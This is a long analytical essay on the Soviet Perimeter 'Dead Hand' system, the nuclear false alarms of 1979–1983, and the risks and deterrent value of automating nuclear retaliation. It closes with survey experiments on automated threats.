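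These writers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though Yarynich was not their only source. Blair interviewed several Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Hoffman drew on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who kept detailed technical notes.

Soviet documents also support Yarynich. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which top commanders would switch on in a crisis and then notify the adversary. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter, which went on duty that year, already worked that way. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea had too little support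 among the leaders and that the Soviet system never operated in that mode.

Former officials have contradicted one another about whether the Soviets had a fully automatic system. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically even if every commander was dead. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a leading missile research institute, said a year later that engineers had designed such a system but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The documents fit Surikov's version better, and if he was right, Korobushin described as real a system he had helped to stop.

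### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. According to Podvig, the leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for that order. After a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, would set up a conference call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from their portable terminals, the Soviet version of the American "football". Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the forces need a code from at least two of the three terminals.

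The preliminary command gave a reserve command post the authority to order retaliation later if certain conditions were met. It did not itself order a launch, so leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence. Blair describes what seems to be the same step as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff that contained part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles.

The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory with instruments that measured ground shocks, radiation and air pressure. If it found them, it checked whether any link to the General Staff still worked. A working link meant that someone could probably still give orders, so the system shut itself down if no further sign of attack appeared within a period Thompson puts at 15 minutes to an hour.

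If the links had failed, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, which Hoffman describes as a deeply buried concrete sphere. The person in charge might be a minister sent there during the crisis or, Thompson writes, a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy.

The officers would send their launch order to command rockets, which carried radio transmitters and stood in hardened silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles away. In a flight of about half an hour, the rockets would pass over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order to any missiles that had survived. The order could therefore get through even if an attack destroyed cables and radio stations on the ground. Blair writes that the missiles could receive the signal and fire without any action by their crews.

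American intelligence watched a test of this last stage on November 13, 1984, without at first recognizing it as unusual. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, and the rocket relayed it in flight to an SS-18 intercontinental missile at a distant base. The missile launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East. The test showed that a rocket could deliver an order to a missile without help from the missile's crew, but it could not show how the system would behave after real nuclear explosions or what the people in the bunker would do.

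### How much the officers could decide

The remaining dispute concerns the crew's role. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated, including the composition of the launch order. Yarynich gave the crew a larger role, telling Thompson that if there had been explosions and all communications were broken, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch". He added that the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human involvement.

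Both descriptions could be accurate, because a person can still refuse to carry out a procedure made up of mechanical steps. The officers may have had orders to use their judgement, or only to complete a checklist. Podvig says that outsiders do not know how much autonomy they had, but he concludes that someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation before a launch.

Thompson suggested to Yarynich that almost any officer in that position would follow the checklist. Yarynich said he couldn't be sure that he himself would press the button. According to a summary of Hoffman's book in Kirkus Reviews, some Soviet commanders wanted computers to do the job because they worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience.

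The officers would also have had no contact with the outside world, so they could not have learned who had attacked, whether the enemy had proposed a ceasefire, or whether a surviving leader was trying to reach them. The CSIS essay and Field are right that Perimeter kept people in the loop, but those people would have known less than almost anyone else asked to make such a decision.

### Waiting instead of launching

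In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, most of the former Soviet officials said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. A leader with that belief and that little time might launch in response to a false warning caused by a radar fault or a flock of geese.

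Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to prevent this mistake. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the system would stand down. If it was real, the leader might die, but the country could still retaliate. A nearby nuclear explosion is also much easier to confirm than a missile launch thousands of miles away. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that on balance he thought Perimeter had made the world safer.

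The reasoning is sound, but Thompson probably overstates Perimeter's role in making Soviet leaders willing to wait. Podvig writes that they had considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but chose to plan for retaliation after an attack. They lacked radars far enough from their borders to give them time to launch on warning, and they expected many of their missiles to survive. Even with everyone in Moscow alive, the normal procedure was to send the preliminary command and wait for confirmation, usually from nuclear explosions. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to launch while an attack was still under way, but only after the first warheads had exploded.

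In Podvig's account, the Soviet plan already relied on waiting, and Perimeter fixed a weakness in it. The weakness was serious because leaders who expected to die in the first minutes of an attack would be tempted to launch sooner, and the equipment would have allowed them to. But neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov, as Thompson quotes them, describes a crisis in which a leader switched Perimeter on and waited.

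Waiting also makes sense only if enough weapons survive. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that about 15 percent of the mobile missile launchers would survive and could destroy 80 targets in the United States, which would be enough to deter almost anyone. General Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of Russia's missile forces from 1994 to 1996, was less confident in a 2018 interview. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news agency report of it. Asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation, Yesin answered that Russia would have few weapons left by the time the system operated. He argued that Russia should adopt a policy of striking first if the United States put new missiles in Europe. He said this even though he believed that Perimeter worked, so its existence does not always persuade people to wait.

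RAND analysts listed the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack among three main ways an unintended nuclear conflict could begin. They describe the system as able to launch without supervision from national leaders, which is true of Perimeter once it has transferred authority. The danger would arise mostly in a crisis, after someone had switched the system on. For a mistaken launch to follow, the system would have to misidentify something else as nuclear explosions and lose contact with the General Staff, and the officers would have to go along with the error. Soviet designers wanted the command system as a whole to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody has published evidence that they met this target.

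### Why the American proposal would not allow the same wait

The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024 would respond to weapons on their way to the United States. The difference from Perimeter matters most when the warning is wrong:

| | Launch on warning | Switch on Perimeter and wait | American automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning is false | A leader may start a nuclear war by mistake | Nothing explodes and the system stands down | The system may start a nuclear war if the error passes its checks |
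| The warning is true and the leaders survive | Missiles launch before the attack lands | Leaders decide after the first explosions | Missiles launch before the attack lands |
| The warning is true and the leaders die | Missiles have already launched | Officers in the bunker can launch what survives | Missiles have already launched |

Perimeter's designers used automation so that Soviet leaders would not have to decide whether to retaliate before incoming missiles landed. Lowther and McGiffin want to use it to make that decision in time. Their system might launch land-based missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy, which Perimeter could not do. However, it would have to act before any nuclear detonations, the one piece of evidence of an attack that is very hard to mistake.

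Perimeter also had only one response, a launch by the surviving forces. This made it cruder than the proposed American system and far more destructive if it acted in error, but its builders did not have to define which stored scenario was "closest" to an attack.

The proposal that Belyakov supported in 1985 is a much closer precedent for the 2024 design than Perimeter is. In both, national leaders would switch on an automatic system during a crisis and tell the adversary. In the Soviet version, as Podvig describes it, the reserve command post would order a launch once all its conditions were met, including nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin's system would require neither. Their design is therefore more automatic than the Soviet one, which the Soviet leadership declined to adopt even though it feared an American first strike.

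### The American counterparts

The United States had most of the parts for a similar system. It deployed its own command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and developed seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. Thompson reports, as do Reiner and Wehsener, that the United States never connected such rockets to an automatic trigger, because officials feared an accident.

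The American rockets solved the same communications problem as the Soviet ones. Someone with authority would decide to retaliate, and the rocket would carry the order if the usual links had failed. The Looking Glass aircraft served the same purpose as the Soviet bunker. A country can automate the delivery of an order almost completely and still have a person decide whether to give it, though the phrase "dead hand" tends to combine the two.

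Blair thought the United States had a doomsday system too, one that relied less on machines and let more people order a launch. He meant pre-delegation, which let American commanders retaliate in much the same conditions as Perimeter's crew, and he wanted the president to revoke whatever remained of it. However, a senior American commander in an aircraft would probably have had more information, and more freedom not to launch, than a junior Soviet officer in a sealed bunker.

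The CSIS essay names a different counterpart, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. This 1980s software planned bomber attacks on Soviet missile launchers. A mobile launcher might have moved since planners last updated the war plan, so faster planning could have made it easier to attack.

The essay calls the project comparable to Perimeter because neither had direct authority to launch, but they otherwise had little in common. Perimeter would help a country retaliate after losing its leaders, while the American software would help living commanders choose targets. The project is a better precedent for the AI that Strategic Command now uses in planning than for an automated retaliation system.

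The two systems could have worked against each other. Soviet confidence in waiting depended partly on mobile launchers that the United States could not find, and Blair reports that some of Perimeter's command rockets were also on mobile launchers. If American software had become good at locating these launchers, Soviet leaders would have had more reason to launch early. AI can therefore make a nuclear crisis more dangerous without controlling any missiles, and Shanahan expresses the same worry when writing about submarines.

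### Perimeter today

According to Ryabikhin, General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in an article that Russia had taken the system out of service in June 1995. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but Karakayev was in a much better position to know whether it was running. Timoshenko also wrote that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently, as the rejected automatic version would have done. Yesin said in 2018 that the system had been improved, but he did not describe its sensors or explain how commanders would switch it on.

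Russia has worked on its wider nuclear command system. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. Ryabikhin describes a new generation of equipment that can send orders straight to missile launchers. He also mentions claims that AI software runs Perimeter's central component, but calls them unconfirmed. No public source establishes whether the system uses AI, how many command rockets it has, or whether its officers can still refuse to launch.

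It is also unclear whether Russia still plans to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be meant mainly to make an attacker less certain, and that the procedures have probably changed little since Soviet times. If he is wrong, Perimeter might now be a backup for a force that plans to launch on warning, and its calming effect would be much smaller.

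Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and then deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, brought the system back into the news in the summer of 2025. He referred to the Dead Hand in a social media post during an online quarrel with President Trump. On August 1, Trump announced on Truth Social that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response.

Medvedev's post added nothing to what outsiders know about Perimeter, and he had no power to use the system, since he no longer held any of the three offices that come with a terminal for authorizing nuclear use. His mention of the Dead Hand still drew a public military response from President Trump. Trump's reply was also vague, because "nuclear submarine" can mean a vessel that carries nuclear missiles or one that only runs on a reactor, and American missile submarines are always on patrol anyway.

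## Could a machine tell an attack from a false alarm?

Unlike Perimeter, the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024 would act on reports from satellites and radars, before any nuclear explosion. Critics often cite false alarms in 1979 and 1983 as evidence that a person is needed to judge whether such reports show a real attack. But officers identified the 1979 alarm as false by checking other sensors, which a machine could also do. In 1983 a Soviet officer had to decide before a second sensor could help him, and he relied partly on judgement.

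### November 1979: an attack the sensors had not detected

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, assesses missile warnings. On November 9, 1979, its displays inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, forwarded an explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had written for President Carter. According to Brown, the NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

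The satellites had reported no launches and the radars had detected no missiles, though both were working normally. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some of this sensor data both directly and through NORAD, compared the two and noticed contradictions within a minute. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the call that includes the president, and concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off during the alert, but the president was not on board.

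*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow reached the live display. This corrects early press reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

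### September 1983: five missiles and no quick second check

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker that monitored the satellites.

Forden explains what went wrong in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields from the side, whereas American satellites looked down on the whole surface of the Earth. The side view was meant to make a rising missile stand out against black space and to make sunlit clouds less likely to confuse the sensor. That night, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximized the sunlight reflected from high clouds. The system had been in service for only about a year and may not have encountered that alignment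 before.

Ground radar could not confirm or refute the report until any missiles had risen above its horizon. According to the CSIS essay, Petrov checked the satellite and found that it was operating properly. He still decided that the alarm was false. Physics Today reports that he did so because he thought the United States would have begun a war with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the radars still showed nothing minutes later. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, he could not relax until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed.

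Sources disagree about what Petrov did next. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Forden says he refused to, but Klare says he waited and then told his superiors it was a computer error. *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a Daily Kos blog post and a weak source, adds that the fifth missile had already triggered an automatic alert to the General Staff. These accounts could all be true if Petrov declined to endorse a warning that his superiors had already received.

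In that case, he was less crucial to preventing a launch than the popular story suggests. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure also supports this, because the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. Forden is more worried, and thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles.

### What a fixed rule would have done

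| Rule | November 1979 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to any attack the warning computer reports | Launch | Launch |
| Respond only if the attack is large | Launch | No launch |
| Respond only if satellites and radars both report the attack directly | No launch | No launch, but only after waiting for radar |

Petrov judged the 1983 warning false, and his best-known reason was that a real attack would involve many more missiles than the five his system reported. That reasoning would have misled an officer in 1979, when the display showed more than 200 missiles in a false alarm. It could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack, because the disguised orbital attack that Wright and Fetter describe would involve only ten warheads.

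The third rule gives the right answer both times without human intuition, and Lowther and McGiffin's design keeps it. Forden's history also supports the rule. In three of the four false alarms he describes, officers held back because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. One of these was in 1995, when Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American submarine missile. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, but Russia's satellites would have shown that no American missiles were rising from their silos.

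The rule works only if the machine gets its data straight from the sensors. In 1979 the false attack data entered at NORAD's computers, after the satellite and radar data came together. If a system had taken its data from those computers, the satellites and radars might have appeared to agree.

The machine would also have to wait for radar, which might not confirm a glider attack until a few minutes before impact. The designers would then be tempted to let the machine act on satellite warnings alone, which were all Petrov had in 1983.

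### How often would an alarm be genuine?

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the system never misses an attack and that, on average, an enemy attacks the United States once in 1,000 years and a false alarm passes every check once in 100 years. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the true ones. In 1,000 years, the system would report about one real attack and ten false ones, so the chance that any given report was real would be 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

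An alarm would be more likely to signal a real attack if better sensors reduced false alarms or if a crisis made an attack more likely.

| Invented case | Real attacks | Convincing false alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 years | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 50% |
| A hundred times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years | 91% |
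| Crisis | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 years | 91% |
| Crisis that also causes false alarms | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years | 50% |

The crisis rates apply only while the crisis lasts. During that time, an alarm is more likely to be real than the same alarm on a quiet day. This part of the calculation favours Lowther and McGiffin, because in their example the president switches to automatic mode during a nuclear crisis. People make a similar adjustment without doing the arithmetic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers doubted the 1979 warning from the start because tension between the superpowers was low.

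But a crisis would probably also produce more false alarms, because both sides would be moving forces and an enemy might be interfering with sensors. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the alarms of 1979 and 1980, argued that they could have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if political tension had been high. In the last row of the table, half of the alarms in a crisis are false, and automatic mode would respond to all of them.

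The president would also want to know how likely a mistaken launch was while the system was switched on. If a convincing false alarm occurred once every 100 years on average, leaving the system on for thirty days would create a risk of about 1 in 1,200. If the crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the risk would be about 1 in 120.

Checks on the American warning system have had to screen out thousands of alerts. After further false alarms in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in eighteen months to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and another 3,703 routine conferences on other events. Only four of these alerts led to a threat assessment conference, and none reached the president's level.

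If a machine had treated each of those four as an attack, it would have been wrong more than twice a year. At that rate, with one real attack in 1,000 years, about 1 in 2,700 of its alarms would have been genuine. The invented rate of one convincing false alarm in 100 years therefore already includes the effect of later checks that catch almost every false alarm.

### Three algorithms that make the same mistake

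Lowther and McGiffin's main new safeguard requires several algorithms of different designs to agree before the system passes on a result. Suppose three algorithms examine satellite data, and each mistakes a harmless event for an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion cases (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that a tenth of each algorithm's mistakes have a cause that makes all three wrong at once. Each algorithm is still wrong once in 1,000 cases, but all three fail together about once in 10,000 cases, which is 100,000 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. Adding more algorithms would hardly help if the same cause made them wrong too.

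Hart and Goldwater counted 147 possibly threatening detections in eighteen months, or 98 a year. If three independent algorithms judged each one, all three would raise a false alarm together about once in 10 million years. If they shared a tenth of their errors, this would happen about once a century, the same rate that made only 9 percent of alarms genuine. The detections are real but old, and the error rates are invented, so this calculation illustrates the problem and is not a forecast.

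The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show two ways that several algorithms could make the same mistake. In 1983, three programs reading the same satellite's data would all have received the same reflected sunlight. Using different designs might have helped if one program had been designed to account for how sunlit clouds appear at that angle, but no design can recover information that the sensor did not collect. In 1979, every algorithm could have worked perfectly and still reported an attack that wasn't happening, because the data described one.

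Agreement protects much better against false alarms when it is between separate sensors. On October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. A rule requiring all three radars to agree would have rejected the report, though only if all three could have detected a missile in that place. Three algorithms all using data from the mistaken radar might well have accepted it.

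The satellite algorithms in the example fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the radar side also failed once in 10,000 cases, and for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong once in 100 million cases, or about once in a million years at the 1979–80 rate. Dual phenomenology, the existing requirement for two kinds of sensor, would therefore reduce errors far more than the algorithms' vote. A fault in the equipment that combines the two sets of data could still defeat this protection.

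The false alarms of June 1980 came from such equipment. Each NORAD message to the other command posts had a field for the number of incoming missiles, normally filled with zeros. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the displays might show 2 missiles, then none, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers were suspicious because the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The sensor readings on the same boards also showed no launches, so the officers thought from the start that the alarm was probably false, according to a Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive.

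Software could make the same comparison, and NORAD later added automatic checks on its messages and built a separate site for testing software. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO judged the 1979 and 1980 computer failures preventable. It was less hopeful about mistaken radar detections, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### Learning to recognize something that has never happened

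The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to rely "entirely on simulated data". In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin pointed to the real data that the warning system already collects.

They are partly right. Such data can teach a machine to recognize a launch, and once radar has tracked the missile, physics gives a fairly good idea of where it will land. But the data contain no example of a launch that should lead to retaliation. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that officers quickly dismissed Soviet test launches, partly because the missiles were generally heading in harmless directions.

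Some of the ambiguous cases were real launches. On March 15, 1980, a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its training. The early track of one missile was consistent with a landing point in the United States, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. Even if many algorithms had correctly identified it as a missile, ruling out an attack would still have required a better track or information that the Soviet navy was training.

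The designers would have to fill the gap with simulated attacks, which would reflect what they expected an attack to look like. This is another way that algorithms with different designs could make the same mistakes, because they may all learn from the same simulations. The 1979 test scenario was a simulated attack, so a system trained on similar scenarios might have rated it a near-perfect example. The same system would probably have rated the random twos of June 1980 a poor match.

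A real attack could also come mixed with erroneous data, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were good at spotting such data could have handled one. They also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every possible scenario. A president's list of stored responses faces the same difficulty, and an algorithm trained on clean simulations might reject a real attack because the data contained errors.

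AI has improved a great deal since Horowitz spoke in 2019, but the training examples are still missing. Self-driving cars, Scharre's example in the 2025 debate, could practise on real roads. The head of Central Command praised AI tools for their speed in the 2026 war with Iran, but that is little evidence of how often they were right. The records of AI failures that Congress was considering that year could eventually give better evidence on reliability, but they would mostly cover conventional operations, where errors are more likely to show up and engineers can correct them.

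Tests in which large language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises are even weaker evidence about this design. They measure how readily a model escalates when it can choose its own moves. The 2024 system would look up a response the president had chosen, so it could start a war by misreading a radar track even if it had no tendency to escalate. The tests are more relevant to software that advises commanders or drafts war plans.

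### Deceiving the system on purpose

The calculations so far cover only accidental mistakes, but an enemy could also cause mistakes deliberately, at the worst moment. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe "adversarial examples", inputs designed to reliably cause errors in a trained model. In 2019 they knew of no robust defence. They add that developers can read a set of written rules but cannot inspect learned behaviour as thoroughly, so a weakness may stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

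An attacker would usually want to hide an attack rather than fake one, because a fake could bring American missiles down on its own territory. Under the agreement rule, an enemy could stop an automatic launch by fooling just one algorithm, since any disagreement sends the decision to a person, while triggering a false launch would require fooling all of them. The rule therefore makes a mistaken war less likely but a missed attack more likely, which is the same tradeoff as in the "always/never" problem.

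A third country or a terrorist group might want a false launch, though, to start a war between the United States and Russia. Convincingly faking 200 rocket plumes in front of a satellite would be close to impossible. Inserting false data into a computer would be easier, although an attacker would need to get into some of the most closely protected computers in the country. The 1979 accident showed that false data inside the warning system could reach several command posts at once.

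Avin and Amadae therefore worry more about systems at the edges of nuclear command, which may have weaker protection. Their examples include the simulators militaries use to plan and test strategies. If the United States trained its algorithms on simulated attacks, an enemy who altered the simulator could introduce the same error into all of them years before a war.

### Would people do better?

In manual mode, the president and officers would have to accept the machine's assessment before anything happened. That safeguard helps only if they are prepared to doubt the machine. Field describes a study of airline-style automation in which pilots told researchers that they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. When the researchers gave them such a warning in a simulator, with no other evidence, the pilots trusted it anyway and afterwards said that there had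 been supporting evidence.

The false memories are the finding most relevant to nuclear warning, because dual phenomenology depends on someone correctly reporting that a second sensor has confirmed the attack. An officer who wrongly remembered a radar report could accidentally defeat the check. Field does not say how many pilots took part or how many made the mistake, so his account shows that automation bias can be serious but not how common it is. A pilot facing an engine fire also has less help than officers at four command posts comparing data by phone.

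The officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted their computers, but they had practice from thousands of conferences about events that turned out to be harmless. An AI filter that removed nearly all of those events would save work and probably be more accurate on ordinary days, but it would also give officers few chances to see the system make a mistake. Horowitz fears that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", and a very reliable machine could make that more likely than a mediocre one.

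Lowther and McGiffin reply that people also make bad decisions under stress, and there is some historical evidence for this. Petrov remembered spending the first fifteen seconds in shock. In June 1980 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after officers had judged the warning false, and stayed in the air for hours.

Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later secretary of defense, gave a more alarming account in his memoirs. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard in a phone call at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute away from phoning the president when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

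Gates places the call during the alarm of November 1979, but Forden says that alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. Gates may have confused it with the one on June 3, 1980, which started at 2:26 a.m. If the rest of the story is accurate, the second set of sensors prevented a mistake Brzezinski was ready to make. The story is better evidence for the value of independent sensors than for the value of human judgement, and a machine that checked those sensors would have avoided the mistake sooner.

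Officials gave different accounts of how close the alarms came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible if GAO meant steps such as launching aircraft, which used some fuel and alarmed the Soviet government but which commanders could reverse within hours.

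People therefore have a good but limited record on these alarms. None of the American warnings that Hart and Goldwater examined reached the president, and none came during a crisis as serious as the one in which Lowther and McGiffin would turn on automatic mode. Trained officers can reject a false warning when they have time to compare several sources, but nobody can infer from their record how often a frightened president would do the same with six minutes left and two sensors that seemed to agree.

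## Would an automatic threat deter better?

A president might accept some risk of a mistaken launch if the same system made a real attack much less likely. Lowther and McGiffin think an automatic system would make an attack less likely. An enemy who plans to strike Washington first hopes that the president will die, lose contact with the forces or run out of time before ordering a response. If retaliation doesn't require the president's order, the enemy gains nothing by preventing that order. How much this improves deterrence depends on how likely the enemy already thinks retaliation is.

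### When surer retaliation changes an attacker's choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker values an unanswered first strike at +10, one that brings nuclear retaliation at −100, and doing nothing at 0. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if *p* is below about 9 percent.

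| Chance of retaliation, in the attacker's view | Value of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | Attack |
| 20% | −12 | Wait |
| 95% | −94.5 | Wait |
| 99% | −98.9 | Wait |

An automatic system that raised the chance of retaliation from 5 to 20 percent would prevent a war, but one that raised it from 95 to 99 percent would change nothing, because the attacker would already have decided to wait. The United States is probably closer to the second case, since an attacker would have to count on every American submarine at sea failing to respond.

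Automation could still matter in a crisis, when waiting may no longer seem safe. Suppose Russian leaders become almost sure the United States is about to attack them, and value waiting at −97. Striking first would seem slightly better than waiting if the chance of retaliation were 95 percent (−94.5), but worse if it were 99 percent (−98.9). The extra four percentage points would then prevent the attack, unless the automatic system also made the Russian leaders more certain that an American attack was coming.

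### Would a leader carry out the threat?

An enemy might also doubt that a president would choose to retaliate. Once warheads had destroyed American cities, firing back would not restore them and might provoke a second attack on whatever was left.

The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can step closer to the edge and make a fatal slip more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

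A leader can make it harder to back down by threatening an enemy in public, keeping missiles on high alert or giving officers authority to launch, but someone must still decide to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated threat should be more believable because the prospect of suicide would not stop a computer from launching unless its programmers had designed it to. Horowitz, a political scientist, told Field in 2019 that the United States could rely on its second strike. He and Joshua Schwartz oppose automated launch, and they wanted to know whether it would help an aggressor.

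### The experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

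In one version of the story, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order in both versions, and the system is on in the automated one.

The participants were:

- 800 members of the British public in September 2023, with about 400 reading each version
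- about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024
- 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024, who each read both versions in random order

Schwartz and Horowitz's 2023 text had two versions, one stating that Putin would make the final decision and the other that a computer would. They removed those statements in 2024 because a person might be able to override a real system. The change made the two versions more alike and gave the theory a harder test.

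| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Higher, but not statistically significant | Higher: 9 points less support for crossing the line |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

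In the 2023 study, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent when the threat was automated, but 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it. In the 2024 public study, people again found the automated threat more believable, though the difference in their willingness to back down was small and could plausibly be due to chance.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they did not think an automated system was more likely to launch but were still less willing to defy it. The nine-percentage-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation. The MPs could also see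 what the researchers had changed, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this rarely distorts results.

An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compares both threats with a vaguer warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons. Among the 2023 participants, an explicit threat of either kind raised the share who thought a launch likely from 35 to 56 percent and reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent. Among the MPs, an explicit threat from Putin increased opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18, about half as much.

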